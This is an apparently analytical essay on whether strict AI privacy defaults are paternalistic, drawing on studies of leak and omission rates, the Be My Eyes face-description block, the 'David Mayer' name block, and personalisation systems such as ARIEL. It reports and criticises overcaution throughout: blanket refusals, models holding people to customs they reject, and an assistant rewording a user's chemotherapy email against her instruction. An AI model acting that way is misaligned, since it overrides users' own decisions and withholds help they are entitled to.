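Tamber and colleagues had a similar problem with one of their own rewards. They trained a scoring model on annotators' preferences and leak marks but left out the omission marks, which they considered too rare to learn from. A small Nvidia model trained with this reward leaked in 28% of replies instead of 56%, but its omission rate rose from 53% to 62%. When they used another reward, in which the scoring model read the annotators' comments on leaks and omissions, the Nvidia model leaked in 29% of replies and omitted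 something in 51%.

The researchers also deducted points from any reply less than half as long as the typical example, to keep models from learning that nearly empty messages are safest. Goel and colleagues showed that training for helpfulness can destroy a model's caution. The length penalty addresses the opposite danger, that training for caution can make a model unhelpful.

### What a direct comparison would need

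None of these studies compares a model that follows the strictest norm with one that follows the majority norm across several communities. The form-filling raters all judged what US citizens would think. *PrivacyAlign* used annotators from more than 20 countries, but all were fluent in English, and it didn't group them by community. The measured increases in refused and incomplete answers come from prompt warnings and training, which make a model more cautious without tying it to anyone's norm.

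The *PrivacyAlign* annotations give a rough idea of how often the two rules could differ when applied to individuals' judgments. Pairs of annotators disagreed about whether a reply leaked in 21.6% of cases. If three people judge each reply and they split, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so a split should occur on about 32% of replies (21.6% × 3/2). The two rules give different labels only when one person sees a leak and the other two don't, so they would differ on at most about a third of these replies. The figure could be quite different with more people, or with whole communities that share a norm.

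### Two blanket restrictions in practice

A restriction on one of OpenAI's products shows what people lose when a rule blocks a whole category of answers. In 2023, Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, began offering photo descriptions generated by GPT-4 with vision. That July, The New York Times reported that the app had stopped describing faces to Jonathan Mosen, a blind user, and told him they were obscured for privacy. OpenAI gave the newspaper two reasons. Some places, such as Illinois and the European Union, require consent for the use of biometric data, and descriptions of faces might include things they shouldn't, such as guesses about someone's gender or emotions.

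Blind users objected that they were missing what a sighted person learns by looking around or in a mirror. In its system card for the model that September, OpenAI acknowledged their requests and said it had found a way for the app to describe faces without naming anyone. The original restriction had treated "she has grey hair and is smiling" the same as "that is your neighbour", although only the second identifies a person. Allowing the first but not the second gave users most of what they had asked for while still protecting people from being identified.

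In late 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the chatbot stopped with an error whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and it restored the name within days. Several other names still triggered the block, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. The case shows that names are a poor basis for blocking, because a block on one David Mayer keeps the chatbot from naming any of them, including those who would like people to find their work. OpenAI's explanation covered only "David Mayer", so the case isn't evidence of a deliberate privacy default.

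## Are strict defaults paternalistic toward people with permissive norms?

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for that person's own good, so whether a strict default is paternalistic depends first on whose information the assistant withholds. When Be My Eyes stopped describing faces, blind users lost descriptions of other people and of themselves. The change could protect a stranger whose face a user asked about, but when users asked about their own faces, it could protect only them.

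### Whose information, and for whose good

Suppose a user asks an assistant to tell her manager that she will be away on Thursdays for chemotherapy. The assistant writes "medical appointments" instead, because it judges that she would be better off keeping the cancer private. This is paternalistic, since the information is hers, she chose who should receive it, and withholding it could protect nobody else. The vaguer wording may also hurt her, because a manager who knew about the chemotherapy would probably plan for longer absences.

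A default that worked as intended wouldn't do this, because her instruction would override it. If she had written only "tell my manager I'll be away on Thursdays", the assistant could leave out the reason without overruling a decision she had made. A strict default for a user's own information becomes paternalistic when the assistant keeps applying it after she has decided otherwise, or when changing it takes so much effort that she gives up.

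If the assistant withholds a neighbour's income, it restricts the user for the neighbour's sake, so it isn't being paternalistic toward the user. Similarly, a law against opening other people's letters isn't paternalistic toward people who want to read them. The user may still have a good complaint, for instance that the restriction is needless. But the assistant is being paternalistic toward the neighbour if he has published his income on his own website and it withholds the figure to protect him.

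Families and communities often regard information as shared, which makes the distinction harder to apply. Suppose a church secretary asks an assistant to turn the week's messages into a prayer list, with each person's illness beside their name. Members expect this because it is how sick people get visits and meals. Of the 40 people on the list, 36 asked to be included and relatives added the other four. Removing every illness would protect those four, but it would also overrule the other 36 for their own good. The assistant could instead print the 36 entries in full and suggest that the secretary check with the other four people.

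The congregation's norm also has a limit that an outsider could miss. Members who want everyone at church to know about an operation may be appalled to find the list on a public website. An assistant that interpreted the norm as permission to make the information public would violate it.

Sometimes one person's information is inseparable from another's. A woman who announces that she carries a harmful variant of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer, also reveals that each of her full siblings has about a 50% chance of carrying it, however she words the announcement. If her sister could veto it, the woman couldn't speak publicly about her own test result. But relatives who regard the result as a family matter might reasonably expect her to talk to them first. An assistant helping her write the announcement could mention her sister's privacy to her once and then write whatever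 she decides.

### The complaint of permissive communities

Opponents of strict defaults can accept that privacy matters and still point out that permissive norms usually have a purpose. Norwegians publish tax lists to check on the state, congregations share news of illness so that people can help, and colleagues who tell each other their salaries can find out who is underpaid. When an assistant withholds such information, users have to justify a practice their community already accepts, while users from strict communities don't have to explain themselves because the assistant's first answer already matches their norm.

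Under the strictest-norm rule, the permissive community loses every disagreement, whatever its reasons and however many members it has, so it always bears this burden. It can fairly object that the developer treats its norm as a mistake to be contained, even if the developer calls this caution. Norwegians can also vote for politicians who would close the tax lists, but they have no vote over who runs an AI company.

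A strict default could also slow changes in norms. Within living memory, many Europeans and Americans hid cancer, depression or homosexuality, and these subjects became easier to mention partly because some people mentioned them. Suppose an assistant writes "health reasons" instead of "depression" in every letter unless the writer insists on naming it. Few letter writers will care much about one phrase, but repeating the substitution across many letters helps keep depression hard to mention.

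The developer can reply that being cautious when it doesn't know a user's norms doesn't imply a view about whose norms are right. A host who knows nothing about her guests may serve a vegetarian meal, and nobody takes this as a judgment on people who eat meat. The reply is reasonable as long as the assistant gives way, without a lecture, when a user supplies the missing information. Guests may well feel judged if the host refuses to let them order meat for themselves.

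Borah and colleagues' study of etiquette suggests that some models hold people to a local custom even when they don't want to follow it. In one set of tests, the researchers told each model the local custom and what the two people in a scene wanted. When both people preferred to depart from the custom, larger open models let them do so only 26.2% of the time. Other guests or relatives may have had a stake in some scenes, and none of the tests was about disclosing information, so this is only indirect evidence about privacy.

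The study's evidence on privacy itself is thin. The researchers collected 4,098 judgments on 63 scenarios from 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. One scenario was set at a coffee meetup in Canada where the custom was to avoid personal questions. All the participants who judged it would have asked directly how busy the other person was, but the models chose to ask only 20% of the time on average. Borah and colleagues conclude that models preserve privacy norms more firmly than people do in casual settings. They base this on a single illustrative case, which is about asking a question rather than passing on an answer.

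People were much stricter in a scenario about salaries in the United States. Of the participants from distant countries, 80% would avoid asking what someone earned, and all of them thought most people would consider avoiding the question appropriate. Participants were also more willing overall to follow the custom in a distant country (79.3% of choices) than in their own (66.0%). The survey didn't sort customs by strictness, but the difference suggests that people with relaxed norms may not resent following someone else's norm in that person's home or with that person's information.

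### Allen's defence of imposed privacy

Anita Allen, a philosopher and law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts that some privacy rules are paternalistic and defends them. *Unpopular Privacy* (Allen, 2011) examines privacy that its intended beneficiaries undervalue. Her examples include limits on the data website operators may collect, laws that make strippers wear thongs, and bans on insider trading, which require people to keep quiet about facts that could earn someone a lot of money. In her view, such laws protect dignity, trust and reputation, and keep people's social, economic and political options open throughout their lives.

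Allen's argument is harder for a liberal to dismiss because it appeals to freedom. The review of her book *Unpopular Privacy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes as controversial her conclusion that anyone committed to personal freedom must accept that a government may impose some privacy on people whether they like it or not. Allen calls this a "rescue mission" on behalf of "uneager beneficiaries". Her reasoning resembles John Stuart Mill's case against letting people sell themselves into slavery, since in both cases a free choice now could remove many free choices later.

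Suppose a 19-year-old is sure she wants to publish an account of a psychotic episode under her real name, and she asks an assistant to help. At 30, when she is looking for work or seeking custody of a child, she may wish she had used a pseudonym, but by then there will be copies she can't delete. Under Allen's argument, her options at 30 carry some weight. This gives the assistant a good reason to suggest a pseudonym, and a much weaker reason to refuse. The argument has little bearing on the email about chemotherapy, which goes to one manager and probably won't limit anyone's life a decade later.

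According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Allen also thinks coercion should be the exception and educating, rewarding or nudging people is always better. A default that users can change is a nudge, so by her standards it needs less justification than a fixed prohibition. She is writing about democratic states, and an AI company would need some other source of authority to impose privacy on adults.

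Allen's most persuasive example isn't paternalistic. In Penn Today's *Do people value their privacy enough?* (2012), she observes that people like the rules that make doctors, lawyers and accountants keep confidences, and she uses these rules to make people more open to other privacy duties. But a doctor's duty of silence restricts the doctor to protect the patient, who can usually waive it. The example therefore supports a strict default for the neighbour's income, but it doesn't directly support protecting the neighbour from his own disclosures.

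In *Eric A. Posner Reviews Anita Allen's "Unpopular Privacy"*, Posner, a law professor, doubts that Allen follows her own thesis that privacy should sometimes be imposed on people. As he reads her, she lets people waive their privacy almost whenever they like and would forbid it only for telemarketing. On veiling, for example, she concludes that the government should leave women alone whether or not they veil, because neither choice harms anyone. If Posner is right, even a prominent defender of imposed privacy would seldom stop an adult from revealing her own information.

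Allen later asked, in *An Ethical Duty to Protect One's Own Information Privacy* (2013), whether people have a moral obligation to protect information about themselves. Even if they do, an assistant would need a further reason to enforce that obligation. Few people would want a shopping assistant to refuse to order cake, even though they may also have a duty to look after their health.

### Solove on what consent can do

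Daniel Solove doubts that privacy law can rely as heavily as it does on individual choice, the principle anti-paternalists defend. The usual legal approach, which he calls privacy self-management, gives people information and choices and then accepts whatever they agree to. Schneier (2013), *The Problems with Managing Privacy by Asking and Giving Consent*, quotes Solove's complaint that this approach "takes refuge in consent". It doesn't distinguish good uses of data from bad ones, so nearly any use becomes legitimate once someone has clicked "agree".

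Solove (2021) adds that managing one's own privacy is a vast and never-ending project that "does not scale". If an assistant sends 50 messages a day containing four personal details each, and the user spends ten seconds approving each detail, she will spend about 33 minutes a day on approvals and will probably soon stop reading them. According to the copy of Solove's abstract in Public Citizen's *Dan Solove takes on the privacy paradox*, people can be perfectly rational and still fail to manage their privacy well. He would rather the law regulated the architecture through which information flows.

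A default is part of that architecture, so Solove's argument gives developers a reason to choose one carefully instead of leaving everything to the user, but it doesn't show that the default should be strict. He is mainly concerned with organisations that collect and use people's data, often for their own purposes, whereas an assistant writing to a manager is doing what its user asked. Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, also concedes that paternalistic measures deny people choice even more directly than meaningless consent does.

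His argument is also a problem for anyone who defends strict defaults by saying that users can opt out. If people are too busy to manage their privacy settings, those with permissive norms are too busy to relax them. The defender can't assume that users pay more attention when they opt out of a strict default than when they consent to sharing.

Part of the difficulty disappears if the assistant distinguishes specific instructions from general ones. A user who says "Tell my manager about the chemotherapy" knows what will be shared and with whom, but one who says "Share my health information whenever it helps" is authorising messages she can't foresee. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2023) proposes that doubtful consent should authorise only a weak and very restricted use of data. Similarly, an assistant could follow the specific instruction without question, but check with the user before relying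 on the general one to tell an insurer about her diagnosis.

### Whether users can simply opt out

Experiments show that many people keep whatever default they are given. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Johnson, Bellman and Lohse asked people who had taken an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about more surveys. About 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to say yes, and about 96% when they had to tick a box to say no. The wording changed along with the default, so the default doesn't account for the whole difference. Still, few of these people can have had a firm preference before they saw the form.

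Easy opt-outs reduce the harm from a wrong default, but they don't show which default is right. Suppose 60 of 100 users want an assistant to give health reasons in work emails and 40 don't, and half of each group never change the setting. A strict default then leaves 30 people with unwanted omissions, and a permissive default leaves 20 with unwanted disclosures. If only a quarter of each group never changed it, those numbers would halve to 15 and 10, but their ratio would stay the same.

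The comparison changes when one group finds it easier to opt out. Suppose refusals are so annoying that only 10% of the 60 people who want to share keep a strict default, while 80% of the 40 who want their information withheld keep a permissive default because they never learn what the assistant disclosed. The strict default then leaves six people with a setting they don't want, compared with 32 under the permissive default. This is probably the best argument for strict defaults with an opt-out, but it holds only if users notice when the assistant withholds something.

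The law professor Lauren Willis studied why people abandon some defaults. *When Nudges Fail* (2013) discusses an American rule that stopped banks from charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off card payments unless the customer had agreed to the overdraft service. Banks earned a lot from these fees, so they promoted the service and made it easy to accept, and many of the customers who overdrew most often accepted it. In *Why Not Privacy by Default?* (2014), Willis expects people to abandon a default against online tracking in the same way. Companies that profit from tracking also design the screens where people choose, and can persuade them to give up the protection.

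The user of an AI assistant may be the one who persuades it to drop a strict default. A user who is refused a neighbour's income notices at once and, as with a penalty default, can get past the refusal by lying. The woman whose assistant left her chemotherapy out of a message may not know that anything is missing. A strict default could therefore be harder to escape when it is paternalistic than when it protects someone else, though no one appears to have tested this. A developer could reduce the paternalism with little effort by having the assistant tell users what it has left out of their own messages and offer to put it back.

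### When a model is stricter than its user

People don't always resent an assistant that is more cautious than they are. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) examines smartphone apps' requests for access to things such as a user's contacts or location. The 307 participants, all in the United States or the United Kingdom, described their privacy preferences in a short statement and then decided whether to allow a series of requests. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read each person's statement and decided the same requests. Participants then saw some of its decisions, with its reasons, and said whether they agreed.

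The table covers the 611 cases where the participant and the model made opposite decisions. The remaining participants in each row were unsure.

| Participant's first decision | Model's decision | Cases | Came to agree with the model | Still disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Deny | 326 | 59.8% | 30.7% |
| Allow once | Deny | 65 | 64.6% | 24.6% |
| Deny | Allow | 220 | 27.3% | 64.1% |

Participants were about twice as likely to accept a decision that was stricter than their own as one that was more permissive. Some had probably been careless in their original decisions, since they had refused only 55% of requests that brought them no apparent benefit or were unrelated to the app's purpose.

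Philosophers distinguish soft paternalism, which checks that a choice is informed, from hard paternalism, which overrides a choice even when it is. These results support the soft kind. Participants agreed after reading the model's reasons, which they could have rejected, whereas a default that silently withholds information gives users no such chance. Nearly a third of those who had allowed access still disagreed, and an assistant that imposed its decision would have overruled them. Groschupp and colleagues note that they can't tell whether the model was right or merely persuasive.

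The researchers simulated a very cautious setting in which the model granted access only when it was completely confident, refused at a much lower level of confidence, and passed the remaining requests to the user. It never granted access that a participant had refused. It decided 64.3% of the requests, and in 30% of those decisions it refused access that the participant had allowed. The requests all concerned participants' own phones, so these refusals went against the choices of the same people the setting was meant to protect.

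### Learning from a person's past choices

An assistant that knew what each user wanted would need a general default less often. In the smartphone study, written statements of preference helped only a little, raising the average participant's agreement with GPT-4o by 4.0 percentage points and with a Mistral model by 2.6. But agreement rose by as much as 55 points for one person and fell by 33 for another. In the extreme cases that Groschupp and colleagues examined, the people who gained most tended to have firm views that matched their decisions, while some of those whose agreement fell had written one thing and done another.

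Past decisions may be a better guide than statements. Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, built a system called ARIEL that decides a new request only if an earlier choice implies the answer. If a user has let a bank have her full social security number to open an account, for example, she would presumably let it have part of the number for the same purpose. ARIEL works in four steps:

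1. It describes each request by the five parameters of contextual integrity.
2. It finds past requests that differ from the new one in at most one parameter.
3. A language model ranks the differing values, for instance by how sensitive the data is or how much the user trusts the recipient.
4. An earlier approval counts in favour of a request that ranks as no riskier, and an earlier refusal counts against one that ranks as no safer. The majority of these votes decides, and if there is no majority, ARIEL asks the user.

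The researchers tested the system on two older surveys, one about smart-home assistants and one about student records. They gave it 60 of each person's answers and had it predict ten more. The table shows the results for GPT-5. Each score, out of 100, combines the share of the model's predictions of that kind that were right with the share of the person's answers of that kind that it predicted correctly.

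| What GPT-5 relied on | Smart home: sharing | Smart home: withholding | Student records: sharing | Student records: withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own idea of general norms | 27.1 | 78.3 | 62.9 | 55.6 |
| Norms found in the survey | 58.4 | 71.1 | 51.2 | 69.2 |
| The person's past choices | 79.0 | 90.6 | 74.0 | 82.9 |
| Past choices, with ARIEL | 87.4 | 94.2 | 84.8 | 89.2 |

When GPT-5 relied on its own idea of general norms in the smart-home survey, it was wrong mainly about the people who were willing to share. Participants rejected 3,235 of the 5,000 test requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored 78.6 for withholding, slightly above GPT-5's 78.3. The student records don't show the same pattern, so general norms are not always too strict for individuals. In both surveys, past choices were a better guide than general norms.

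ARIEL's further advantage comes largely from referring some requests to the user instead of deciding them. With GPT-5, it decided only 76% of the smart-home requests and 53% of those about student records, and the table leaves out the rest. On the smart-home requests that ARIEL decided, it scored 87.4 for sharing, while GPT-5 alone scored 85.7 by reading the person's past choices. On the requests that ARIEL referred to the user, this simpler method scored only 60.4 for sharing, so those tended to be the harder cases.

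The system can fail when a person's preferences don't follow a single ranking. Flemings and colleagues give the example of someone who would rather share her social security number than her income with a parent, but would rather share her income with a friend. Some participants also contradicted themselves. One refused to share bank details for making transactions, then approved the same request without a stated purpose.

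The surveys also measured people's preferences at a single time, and these can change. The researchers suggest that an assistant could occasionally ask a user to confirm a decision it would otherwise make alone. A new user has no past choices for the assistant to learn from, so the developer's default still applies to her first requests unless the assistant asks her.
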